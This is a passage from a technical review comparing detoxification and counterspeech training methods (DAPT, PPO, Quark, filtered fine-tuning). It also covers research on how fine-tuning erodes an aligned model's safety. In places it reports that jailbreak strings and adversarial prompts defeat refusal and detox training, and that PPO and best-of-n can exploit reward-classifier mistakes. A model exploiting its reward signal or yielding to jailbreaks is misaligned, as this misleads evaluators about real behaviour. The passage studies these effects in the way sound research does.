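|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untouched | Web | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| DAPT | Web | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| PPO | Web | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Quark | Web | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large, untouched | Stories | 0.572 | 0.610 | 12.99 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
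| DAPT | Stories | 0.442 | 0.363 | 38.11 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| PPO | Stories | 0.234 | 0.048 | 15.49 | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| Quark | Stories | 0.193 | 0.018 | 14.49 | 0.82 / 0.85 |

DAPT reduced toxicity probability on the web prompts by about a third, while PPO and Quark reduced it by more than 90%. The gap is just as wide on the story prompts, so PPO and Quark did not just learn to handle one kind of prompt. The difference between PPO and Quark is much less certain, because Lu and colleagues wrote the PPO baseline themselves and lacked the computing resources to repeat the runs often enough for stable confidence intervals.

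The perplexity column makes DAPT look worse than it was, because Lu and colleagues copied the DAPT figures from *DExperts*, where untouched GPT-2 has a perplexity of 25.45 on the web prompts rather than 11.31. DAPT raised perplexity by 23% over the *DExperts* baseline, while PPO raised it by 26% and Quark by 10% over the 11.31 baseline. Training on filtered web text therefore probably reduced fluency about as much as PPO did, with a much smaller reduction in toxicity.

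Human ratings differed less between the methods than Perspective scores did. On the web prompts, raters judged Quark's text less toxic than DAPT's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. Quark and PPO also tied at 12% each, although the paper's text says that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline. On the story prompts, raters favored Quark by 16% to 10% over DAPT and by 15% to 8% over PPO.

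The ties on the web prompts don't refute the automatic scores, because the raters had very little toxic text to find. They compared two continuations from each model on each of 100 prompts. If all prompts were equally risky, the models' toxicity probabilities would mean that about 1.8% of DAPT's continuations and 0.14% of Quark's were toxic. The raters would then have seen about four toxic texts in 200 from DAPT and probably none from Quark. A test this small cannot confirm the gap, so the evidence for it on these prompts comes almost entirely from the classifier that supplied the reward.

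### The same methods on sentiment

Human raters can see differences in sentiment more easily than differences in toxicity. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write more positively or more negatively, using a sentiment classifier both to provide the reward and to score the results. The DAPT models were trained on the most positive or most negative 2% of OpenWebText. The hardest prompts were those GPT-2 had continued with the wrong sentiment in nearly all of 25 attempts. The table gives the percentage of continuations that the classifier called positive.

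| Model | Aim positive, neutral prompts | Aim positive, negative prompts | Aim negative, neutral prompts | Aim negative, positive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untouched | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 99.1 |
| DAPT | 77.2 | 14.2 | 33.3 | 87.4 |
| PPO | 94.1 | 43.1 | 3.7 | 32.2 |
| Quark | 95.0 | 46.6 | 2.8 | 27.5 |

When the aim was positive text, the methods ranked in the same order as for toxicity, and this time the human ratings agreed with the classifier's. Raters found Quark's text more positive than DAPT's in 48% of comparisons and less positive in 12%.

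Fine-tuning on filtered human text could also produce a strong effect. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 4,000 positive movie reviews, it continued negative prompts positively 43.8% of the time, about as often as the PPO model. But perplexity more than doubled, from 29 to 64, and the model tended to turn every subject toward movies. Reinforcement learning may also have caused some drift toward movies. One PPO sample that Lu and colleagues print moves from Japanese car ownership to a "gripe with this film", possibly because the classifier had learned sentiment from movie reviews.

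### How much the source of the text explains

DAPT differs from PPO and Quark in several ways, so the size of the gap between them doesn't measure the advantage of reinforcement learning over filtering. Most importantly, DAPT trained on web pages, while PPO and Quark trained on the model's own samples. Unlike DAPT, PPO and Quark also practised on 85,000 prompts of the same kind as the web test prompts, received new samples throughout training and had a KL penalty.

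Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of where the fine-tuning text comes from. They had their 1.3-billion-parameter model write 100,000 documents without a prompt, then fine-tuned it on the half that Perspective scored as less toxic. They also fine-tuned the original model on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, about three times as many documents. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability was 51% before fine-tuning, 33% after fine-tuning on the web text and 28% after fine-tuning on the model's own text. Average accuracy on nine unrelated tasks stayed at about 54% in every case. Perplexity on held-out pretraining text rose from 10.2 to 10.4 with the web text and to 11.2 with the model's own text.

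Fine-tuning on the model's own text worked better, but the improvement was far too small to explain the results of PPO and Quark. The experiment used only one round of fine-tuning and a lenient filter. Keeping half of the samples gives a target only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting distribution, and training on documents written without a prompt doesn't teach the model to handle provocative prompts. Best-of-n sampling from the model without fine-tuning also reached 28%. Applying it to the fine-tuned model lowered this to 11%, so the two approaches complemented each other.

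Model size made little difference to toxicity before fine-tuning, but the larger models were harder to change. Fine-tuning a model on its own filtered text reduced toxic outputs by 37% at 8.3 billion parameters and by 27% at 530 billion.

These experiments suggest that training a model on its own samples helps, and that sampling repeatedly on relevant prompts helps considerably more. They don't show whether PPO would beat a carefully tuned filter that had the same prompts and the same number of rounds of fresh samples. They also started from a model with plenty of bad behavior to remove, and filtering can give quite different results when the starting model is already aligned.

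### Detoxification work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often test detoxification methods on pretrained models. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses them because they have had no safety training and so are more likely to produce toxic text when a prompt provokes it. Its experiments include Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, and GPT-2 Large.

Researchers still use supervised training on better text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B on detoxified texts. *UniDetox* (2025) fine-tunes the three larger models on detoxifying text derived from GPT-2 XL, and all three became less toxic. Fine-tuning on text sampled directly from GPT-2 XL also made other models less toxic. Some of the improvement in such experiments may therefore come from further training on almost any bland text rather than from the toxicity label.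 An experiment could check this by including a model fine-tuned on unfiltered samples.

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists a toxicity probability of 0.026 for GPT-2 Large trained with DPO, lower than for either PPO or Quark. Its table gives unmodified GPT-2 a probability of 0.254, while the figures for DAPT, PPO and Quark are the same as in 2022. The table probably mixes old and new measurements, since DAPT's 0.360 would otherwise mean that training on non-toxic text had made GPT-2 more toxic. Wang and colleagues had already warned that Perspective's scores change as Google updates the classifier.

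A low toxicity score may also overstate how thoroughly training has removed the behaviour. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report that adversarial prompts can get around DPO and similar training, and that further fine-tuning easily undoes it. After such training, simple classifiers can still find harmful directions in the model's internal activations. Their own method trains the model to represent toxic continuations in the same way as harmless ones.

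Toxicity labels may increasingly come from language models themselves. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models detect toxic sentences consistently better than their pretrained versions, although it still uses Perspective to score toxicity. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026. Comparing a new method with DAPT, PPO or Quark will then require scoring the outputs of every method again with a different classifier.

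## Replies to hate speech that lead to civil conversations

Hong and colleagues studied counterspeech, or replies to hateful comments. They started from the aligned model Llama2-7b-chat, whereas the GPT-2 experiments started from a model with no training in how to behave. A reader could usually tell from GPT-2's text alone whether it was toxic, but Hong and colleagues judged replies by what happened next in the conversation.

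PPO raised the share of replies that the reward classifier labeled likely to lead to a civil conversation from 23% to 77%, while filtered fine-tuning on Reddit replies lowered it to 18%. Few experiments compare the two methods this directly on one aligned model. The numbers are hard to interpret, however, because the two methods trained on text by different writers and the classifier is barely better than guessing.

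### The two outcomes

Hong and colleagues trained separately toward a civil conversation and toward the hateful author's return without hate. The incivility score behind the first outcome comes from Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*. For each person in the later conversation, take the square root of the number of uncivil comments that person posted, and add up the results to get U. Do the same for civil comments to get C. The score is

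0.8 × U − 0.2 × C

Because of the square root, four insults from one person count for less than one insult each from four people. With these weights, it takes civil comments from four different people to cancel one uncivil comment. Yu and colleagues chose 0.8 by judgment and say other platforms might prefer another value. They call the highest quarter of scores (above 0.22) high incivility, the lowest quarter (−0.20 or less) low, and the rest medium.

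| What follows the reply | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Medium |
| One civil comment | −0.20 | Low |
| One uncivil comment | 0.80 | High |
| One uncivil comment and four civil ones from four people | 0 | Medium |
| One uncivil comment and four civil ones from one person | 0.40 | High |
| Four uncivil comments from one person | 1.60 | High |
| Four uncivil comments from four people | 3.20 | High |

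A reply gets the best level if even one person answers it with a civil comment. A reply that no one answers gets the medium level, so ending a quarrel scores worse than drawing one polite answer, though a forum operator might well prefer the quarrel to end.

The score works well as a summary of a conversation that has already happened. Two research assistants compared 240 pairs of conversations and agreed on which was more uncivil in 194. The score matched their judgment in 183 of those 194 pairs, while the plain percentage of uncivil comments matched it in 172.

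The second outcome is what the hateful author did after a reply, which Hong and colleagues knew for 27,941 replies. The author came back without hate after 49% of them, which is the result the researchers wanted. The author did not come back after 30% and came back with more hate after 21%.

### Forecasting the outcome from the reply

The data consisted of 41,727 hateful comments and replies from 39 Reddit communities. Classifiers identified the hateful comments and any uncivil comments that came later. After 28% of the replies, the conversation had low incivility.

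A newly generated reply has no later conversation to score, so Hong and colleagues trained two more classifiers to forecast the outcomes. Both used RoBERTa, a language model commonly fine-tuned to classify text, and read only the hateful comment and the reply. The incivility classifier classified 48% of replies not used in training correctly, while always answering "medium" would have been correct for 49%. The return classifier was correct for 51%, compared with 49% for always answering "returns without hate". The classifiers are still somewhat informative because they identify some of the rarer outcomes, which a constant guess never does.

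The wording of a reply may have little effect on the conversation that follows. Yu and colleagues measured their classifiers with F1, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, on a scale from 0 to 1. A constant guess scored 0.32. A classifier that read only the hateful comment scored 0.42, one that read only the reply scored 0.44, and one that read both scored 0.46. Most of what the classifier can predict is therefore predictable before anyone replies.

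Yu and colleagues retrained a classifier on a simpler task than the three-way forecast, separating the 5% of replies followed by the most incivility from the 5% followed by the least. Its F1 was 0.75. They also read 200 of their best three-way model's errors. Of these, 18% were rude replies that had led to low incivility, and another 16% were polite replies that had led to high incivility.

Hong and colleagues accept that their classifiers are imperfect but argue that these are good enough to rank the methods. The same classifiers supplied PPO's reward, picked the winning reply in best-of-n, and produced the final scores.

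### Training and test data

The test used 2,843 items from an older collection in which crowd workers had written replies to hateful Reddit comments. The workers' replies served as a human reference.

The plain prompt asked for counterspeech in the style of Reddit. Hong and colleagues also tried adding a clause that requested low incivility, and another that asked for a reply that would bring the hateful author back to engage constructively. In best-of-ten, the classifier picked from ten replies the one it rated most likely to lead to the wanted outcome.

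For filtered fine-tuning, Hong and colleagues made two training sets from the Reddit data. One contained replies that were followed by low incivility, and the other contained replies after which the hateful author returned without hate. Ordinary Reddit users wrote all the replies, and the labels came from the recorded conversations.

For PPO, the model wrote its own replies to comments from the crowd workers' collection. One version used a reward of 0 to 2 points from the incivility classifier, and the other used a reward from the return classifier. Both included a KL penalty. Nobody had responded to these replies, so the label was only a prediction.

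PPO may also have had an advantage in the test, because its training data probably included many of the same hateful comments. The crowd workers' collection has 14,208 pairs but only 5,020 conversations, and Hong and colleagues assigned pairs to training or testing at random, so pairs from the same conversation could be in both sets. The filtered models were trained on comments from a different collection.

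### The results

The table gives the percentage of test items for which the classifiers forecast each outcome.

| Method | Low incivility | Return without hate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23 | 18 |
| Prompt asking for civility | 54 | 49 |
| Prompt asking for return | 44 | 45 |
| Best of ten, prompt and selection for civility | 86 | 55 |
| Best of ten, prompt and selection for return | 50 | 86 |
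| Fine-tuning on replies with civil aftermath | 18 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning on replies with non-hateful return | 19 | 35 |
| PPO for civility | 77 | 71 |
| PPO for return | 67 | 62 |
| Crowd workers' replies | 27 | 37 |

Filtered fine-tuning made the model slightly worse on civility and better on return. Adding a single clause to the prompt, which needed no training, did much better on both outcomes, and PPO did better still. Best-of-ten beat PPO on whichever outcome it selected for, by 9 points on civility and 24 on return.

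At least one of ten replies succeeded for 86% of the comments. That figure would be close to 100% if every comment had a 54% chance of getting a civil outcome from a single reply. The model gave no usable reply to 8% of the comments, which accounts for more than half of the shortfall. For most of the rest, the classifier probably predicts an uncivil outcome whatever the reply, as one would expect if it relies heavily on the hateful comment.

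These percentages count an empty reply as a failure. With the plain prompt, Llama2-7b-chat gave a valid reply to only 83% of comments, while every fine-tuned and PPO model answered all of them. Counting only valid replies, the plain prompt scores about 28% on civility and 22% on return. This makes filtered fine-tuning's drop in civility look larger (from 28% to 18%) and its gain in return look smaller (from 22% to 35%). The correction is uncertain because the forecasts for the plain prompt add up to 2,676 replies, and 83% of the test set would be only 2,360. With the larger total, the plain prompt would score 24% on civility.

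### Why filtered fine-tuning did badly

In their conference talk slides, Hong and colleagues list prompting, selection and reinforcement learning as the effective strategies and leave out fine-tuning. They also note that human-written counterspeech often fails to produce the outcomes they wanted. This is a plausible partial explanation, but they ran no experiment to test it.

The test put the filtered models at a disadvantage. On the Reddit data, the classifier recognised only 27% of the replies that really did lead to low incivility, so a filtered model that imitated such replies perfectly would have scored about 27%. (The crowd workers also scored 27%, by coincidence.) PPO and best-of-ten optimised the classifier's forecast directly, so their scores could approach 100%.

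The same figures show that the filter could have added little. The classifier's error rates imply that it forecasts low incivility for about 21% of all Reddit replies, so a model that perfectly imitated the filtered set would beat one that perfectly imitated unfiltered Reddit by only six points. For the return outcome, the two models would score 70% and about 64%, also a six-point difference. These estimates assume that the classifiers behave the same way on the test comments, which come from another collection. Still, any effect of learning to write like a Reddit user would outweigh the effect of the label if it were larger than six points.

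The results fit that explanation. The two filtered models were trained toward different outcomes but scored almost the same on both. The paper reports civility rates of 18% and 19% for them, but counts in a second table work out to 21% and 17%, which reverses which model was more civil. The two models' text also had the most varied vocabulary of any method, the least word overlap with the crowd workers' replies, and some of the lowest grammar scores.

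Some of the training text was probably bad in itself. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a user answers an insult with "I think you might be the idiot here" and a slur, and the conversation that follows has low incivility. Filtering by outcome keeps this reply, which a filter for tone would have removed. Llama2-7b-chat, an aligned model, would rarely have written such a reply before fine-tuning, but training on enough of them could teach it to be rude.

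The two models might also score alike for other reasons. Their training sets must overlap, because a reply qualifies for both if the hateful author comes back once, politely, and nobody else comments. The label is also noisy, so some kept replies succeeded by luck, as in the earlier example of the levers. Since one civil comment is enough to meet the threshold, luck may explain a large share of the successes.

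*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, a follow-up by Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024), gives some reason for caution about the Reddit-style explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on several collections and trained a classifier to distinguish its replies from human ones. The classifier's F1 was 0.97 when Llama 2 was trained on Hong and colleagues' outcome-selected replies, and 0.87 when it was trained on the crowd workers' Reddit replies. If the first model had simply learned to write like people on Reddit, its text should have been harder to identify. But the human replies in that study came from crowd workers as well as Reddit users, so the result doesn't rule out a large shift toward Reddit style.

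Hong and colleagues did not train a model on a random, unfiltered sample of the same Reddit replies, which would help to settle this. If that model also scored 18% on civility, the label would have made no difference. If it scored 10%, the label would have helped, but the Reddit text would have lowered the score by more than the label raised it. They also did not train a model on replies that led to high incivility, which would be another useful comparison, similar to the model that Gehman and colleagues trained on the most toxic web pages.

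The researchers also fine-tuned the model on four collections of replies not filtered by outcome. Crowd workers wrote two of them, and the other two contained replies that experts at non-governmental organisations wrote or edited. Of these four models, the one trained on CONAN, an expert-written collection, did best on civility, and it beat both outcome-filtered models. All four also improved return more than the outcome-filtered models did. For this starting model, carefully written replies with no outcome label were therefore more useful training data than Reddit replies filtered by outcome.

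Training on careful writers' replies did not guarantee a good result either. The model trained on the crowd workers' Reddit replies scored 11% on civility, while the workers' own replies scored 27%. Hong and colleagues do not explain the gap. A fine-tuned model can score well below the text it imitates, so the quality of the training text does not reliably predict how well the model will do.

Hong and colleagues did not fine-tune Llama2-7b-chat on its own filtered replies, which would have been the most informative missing experiment. They already had the software to generate ten replies and select the best. Running it on the training comments would have produced a filtered set written by the same model whose replies PPO learned from, and labeled by the same classifier. In the ideal case, the fine-tuned model would have approached best-of-ten's 86% while generating only one reply per comment.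 Without this experiment, we cannot tell from the difference between 18% and 77% how much reinforcement learning itself contributed.

### What PPO changed

PPO improved both scores, but it did not target them precisely. The version trained to get hateful authors to return politely scored 62% on that outcome, while the version trained for civility scored 71% on it.

The two classifiers measure different things. Compared with the matching prompt alone, selecting the best of ten replies for civility raised civility by 32 points and return by only 6, while selecting for return raised return by 41 points and civility by 6. PPO for civility raised civility by 54 points and return by 53 over the plain prompt, so it must have trained the model to write a kind of reply that both classifiers score highly.

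The added clause in the prompt had a similar effect. Asking for civility raised both outcomes by 31 points, and it raised return slightly more than asking for return did. Much of PPO's gain may therefore have come from making the model do by default what it could already do on request. Hong and colleagues report that many PPO replies were general statements, for example that a comment contains insults and that everyone deserves respect. Such replies suit almost any hateful comment.

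Because Llama2-7b-chat sometimes refuses to answer hateful comments, Hong and colleagues also ran PPO on the model that had first been trained on the crowd workers' replies, and got very different results.

| PPO after fine-tuning on crowd workers' replies | Low incivility | Return without hate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for civility | 30 | 48 |
| Trained for return | 18 | 57 |

Each of these models did better on the outcome it was trained for, so control was more precise than when PPO started from the original model. Civility nearly tripled from the fine-tuned starting model's 11% but stayed far below 77%. Fine-tuning on the crowd workers' text had made a fairly good model worse, and PPO did not make up for the loss.

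The replies also lost nearly all their variety. The model trained for civility used no words that were absent from the crowd workers' replies, and the one trained for return used 12, compared with 147 before PPO. Crowd workers seem to have reused a few phrases, and fine-tuning taught the model to do the same. A model that writes nearly the same reply every time gives PPO few alternatives to compare, which may explain the small improvement. An automatic quality score did not reflect this loss of variety. It combines grammar, repetition and focus within a single text, and the model trained for return scored highest.

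### How much a predicted success is worth

The error rates allow a rough estimate of what these percentages would mean in real conversations. Hong and colleagues report the same scores for their incivility classifier as Yu and colleagues do for the plain version of theirs. In Yu and colleagues' data, low incivility follows a quarter of replies by definition. It followed 32% of the replies for which the classifier forecast it, and about 23% of the others.

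If these rates held for generated replies, PPO's increase from 23% to 77% would correspond to a real increase from about 25% to 30%. The decrease from 23% to 18% after filtered fine-tuning would correspond to a real decrease of less than half a percentage point. Forecasts of a return without hate were right 54% of the time, but such a return also followed about 40% of unfavourable forecasts. At those rates, PPO's increase from 18% to 71% would correspond to a real increase of about seven percentage points.

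Even these figures may be too favourable to PPO and best-of-ten, because both can exploit the classifier's mistakes. The ranking is therefore good evidence of how well each method scores on the classifier, but weak evidence of how Reddit users would respond. The methods might all have little effect on a real conversation, and the differences between them might be too small to notice.

### The human raters

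Hong and colleagues chose the model with the highest predicted civility from each family of methods. In a blind evaluation, human raters judged 50 replies from each of four models, answering yes or no on whether each reply was suitable, relevant and likely to be effective.

| Model | Suitable | Relevant | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for civility | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Best of ten for civility | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
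| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| PPO for civility | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The fine-tuned model that came first on effectiveness was trained on CONAN. The raters never saw the outcome-filtered models, so their preference is not evidence for or against filtering by outcome. That model's lead over PPO was also only four replies out of 50, which could easily be chance, particularly as the raters initially agreed on effectiveness only 64% of the time.

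The low rating for best-of-ten is more informative. It ranked first on the classifier, at 86%, but the raters thought only 27 of its 50 replies would work, compared with 36 for PPO and 40 for the CONAN model. Many of the prompted replies were long, and some were written as titled essays, letters or invented conversations between several users. They addressed the hateful comment but would have looked strange on Reddit. Choosing among ten replies can't fix this if all ten have the problem and the classifier doesn't penalise it.

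The CONAN replies were short and suited the setting better, although some missed the point of the comment and some used derogatory language. Fine-tuning on human text therefore had an advantage in form that the outcome classifier did not measure. Song and colleagues found something similar when they rebuilt the methods. Their classifier separated human replies from the reinforcement learning model's replies almost perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00, and from the fine-tuned model's replies with an F1 of 0.86. Overall, the machine-written replies were more polite than the human ones and less specific to the comment.

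### Later work on outcomes

Several later studies try to improve the label. *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (2024) adds prosocial behaviour to the measure of a conversation, which distinguishes supportive comments from those that merely contain no insults. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) uses real conversations to forecast whether a hateful author will stay away, return with hate or return without it. A more accurate forecast would improve both the reward for PPO and the evaluation of replies, but its accuracy would be limited by how well the wording of a reply predicts what happens next.

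Context might help with that limit. According to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), most systems still generate a reply mainly from the toxic message and make little use of the wider conversation or information about the person who wrote the message. Hong and colleagues also say that the surrounding conversation and the users' identities are influences their classifiers could not take into account.

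Another approach is to continue the conversation with a simulated user. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) used language models to play users with low, medium or high resistance to calming down, and measured whether the conflict grew, stalled or eased. A prompt based on nonviolent communication, a method for expressing needs without blame, reduced escalation. With the most resistant users, most of the conversations that the prompt kept from escalating stalled instead of easing. A developer could use such a simulation to reward or filter replies, but the model might then learn to calm simulated users in ways that don't work on people.

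Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, had already posted 753 machine-written replies under hateful tweets about Ukrainian refugees in Poland, and compared the engagement that followed with that on tweets left alone. Among tweets with at least ten views, the replies reduced engagement by more than 20%. The experiment did not compare training methods, but it shows that researchers can measure the effect of generated replies on real users. Podolak and colleagues wanted fewer people to engage with the hateful tweet, which is nearly the opposite of what the incivility score used by Hong and colleagues rewards, since that score gives its best values to long, busy and polite conversations.

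## Training an aligned model on text written by others

Hong and colleagues' filtered models wrote less civil replies than the aligned model they started from. Some of the Reddit text used to train them was rude, but even acceptable text can make an aligned model worse if the model would hardly ever have written it.

### Two civil replies with very different losses

Suppose a forum user complains that a moderator deleted her post, and a forum regular replies, "Ugh, that really stinks, sorry mate". The model would probably answer, "I'm sorry this happened to you". Both replies pass a civility filter. Fine-tuning then minimises the loss, which for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

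| Model's reply | Probability | Loss | Person's reply | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm | 0.60 | 0.51 | Ugh | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| sorry | 0.80 | 0.22 | that | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| this | 0.40 | 0.92 | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| happened | 0.70 | 0.36 | stinks | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.11 | sorry | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| you | 0.98 | 0.02 | mate | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Whole reply | 0.12 | 2.1 | Whole reply | 0.0000000002 | 22.3 |

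The person's reply has ten times the loss of the model's. The difference comes entirely from slang and an opening the model rarely uses, not from civility. Each token's push is again one minus its probability, so the pushes add up to 1.6 for the model's reply and 5.6 for the person's.

Any probability that "Ugh" gains comes from other words. If training raises it from 0.001 to 0.1 and the other openings shrink in proportion, "I'm" falls from 0.60 to 0.54. A single example would not cause that large a change, but thousands of replies with similar habits could. The same parameters determine how the model begins its answers to everyone else, and aligned models often begin refusals with "I'm sorry" too. Training on forum chat might therefore weaken refusals of harmful requests, even if the forum contains no such requests. The risk is smaller for a pretrained model, which has no habit of refusing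 and already gives slang a fair amount of probability.

### Safety losses from harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless, commonly used datasets can unintentionally weaken its safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful text does.

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured the loss and tested a remedy. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, the aligned model used in the hate-speech experiments, on public datasets of questions and answers. For the remedy, they first showed the model each question with its original answer and asked it to write its own response, using that answer as a guide. On mathematical problems, they kept the model's response only if its final answer matched the original, and otherwise used the original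 text. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting dataset.

The table shows how often the model responded safely to harmful requests, how often it did so when the request ended in a string designed to defeat refusals (a jailbreak), and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model. Each cell gives the figure for the original answers first, then the one for the rewritten answers.

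| Training data | Safe, plain request (%) | Safe, jailbreak (%) | Preferred by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 82.1 / 87.1 | 54.8 / 65.6 | 23.4 / 66.7 |
| Dolly (mixed tasks) | 81.7 / 96.4 | 26.5 / 72.7 | 22.1 / 61.6 |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 96.7 / 97.9 | 83.7 / 88.7 | 76.5 / 76.1 |
| OpenHermes (mostly GPT-4 text) | 91.5 / 96.0 | 61.5 / 87.5 | 65.3 / 72.9 |

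Training on arithmetic made the model comply with harmful requests more often, and its ordinary answers did much worse when GPT-4 judged them. Its scores on general knowledge barely changed, so the training had mostly harmed its behaviour rather than its knowledge. Part of the measured drop in safety may come from changes in how the model worded its refusals, because Yang and colleagues identified safe responses by searching for keywords, which could miss a refusal in unfamiliar words and count it as unsafe.

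Some outside text did less damage. The programming data slightly reduced safety but made the answers more popular. OpenHermes hardly affected popularity, perhaps because another chat model had written most of it, but safety under jailbreaks still fell by 27 points. The people who compiled OpenHermes had filtered out refusals, which may have contributed to the drop.

Rewriting improved results on nearly every measure without impeding learning. Accuracy on GSM8K was 29.4% before training, 31.9% after training on the original solutions and 34.4% after training on the rewritten ones. When Yang and colleagues mixed original and rewritten answers, a larger share of rewritten ones led to smaller parameter changes and less forgetting. However, safety under jailbreaks was still 23 points lower after training on the rewritten GSM8K data than before training.

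The forum operator would have another problem if the label records what happened after a reply. The label would describe the outcome of the original reply, and nobody knows how the user would have responded to the rewritten version. With arithmetic, a program can check the answer again after the rewrite.

A later method from 2026, also called self-distillation fine-tuning, does the rewriting during training. The model answers from the question alone, and a slowly updated copy that also sees the reference answer supplies the token probabilities to imitate at each point in the model's answer. This makes the training on-policy without requiring a reward. However, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that if the copy's distribution differs from the closest equally successful one, the model drifts further than it needs to, which implies more forgetting if drift causes forgetting.

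### RL's Razor

That last assumption comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an aligned model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each mathematical problem, DeepSeek R1 wrote up to 16 solutions, and they kept one with the correct final answer. They did the same for chemistry with GPT-4o. Their supervised training on these two tasks was therefore filtered fine-tuning on another model's text, with a program checking the answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

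Badly chosen settings can make any training method appear to cause more forgetting than it has to, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. They measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning could match the improvement only by losing other abilities. The trade-off was worst in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. On the chemistry task, supervised fine-tuning showed the same trade-off with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

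To find out what forgetting depends on, the team used a toy problem small enough to run about 500 times for each training method. They trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Reinforcement learning could settle on any of these answers, while supervised training imposed an arbitrary choice, such as 0 for every even digit.

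How much the network forgot about clothes tracked the KL divergence from the starting network to the trained one, measured on the digits. A curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. The size of the parameter changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the same kind of curve fitted to the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

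Shenfeld and colleagues then used supervised learning to train the network on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, which is what filtering the starting network's own answers would aim for. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned a model on text from one already trained with reinforcement learning, and it matched that model's trade-off. Both results suggest that the distribution a model trains on matters more than the algorithm.

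Reinforcement learning's use of failures could also have explained the gap. To separate it from the effect of fresh samples, the researchers compared four methods on chemistry:

| Method | Who wrote the text | Trains against wrong answers | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model, fresh at each step | Yes | Little forgetting |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model, fresh at each step | No | Much like GRPO |
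| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No | Much forgetting |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Much like supervised fine-tuning |

The source of the text mattered much more than whether training used wrong answers. 1–0 Reinforce ignores wrong answers, so it amounts to filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples at every step. Filtered fine-tuning can evidently preserve old abilities if it uses text that the model has just written.

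### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using four instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families. In each run, they trained a model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general knowledge questions, or combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, mathematics and two measures of safety. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the supervised training text, and a program removed wrong answers. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average loss on the rest, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

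| Model and method | Arithmetic | Knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
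| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

Some of the losses were nearly total. In a test of ordinary conversation against GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of comparisons before further training. After training on arithmetic, it won none if the training was supervised and 42.0% if it used reinforcement learning.

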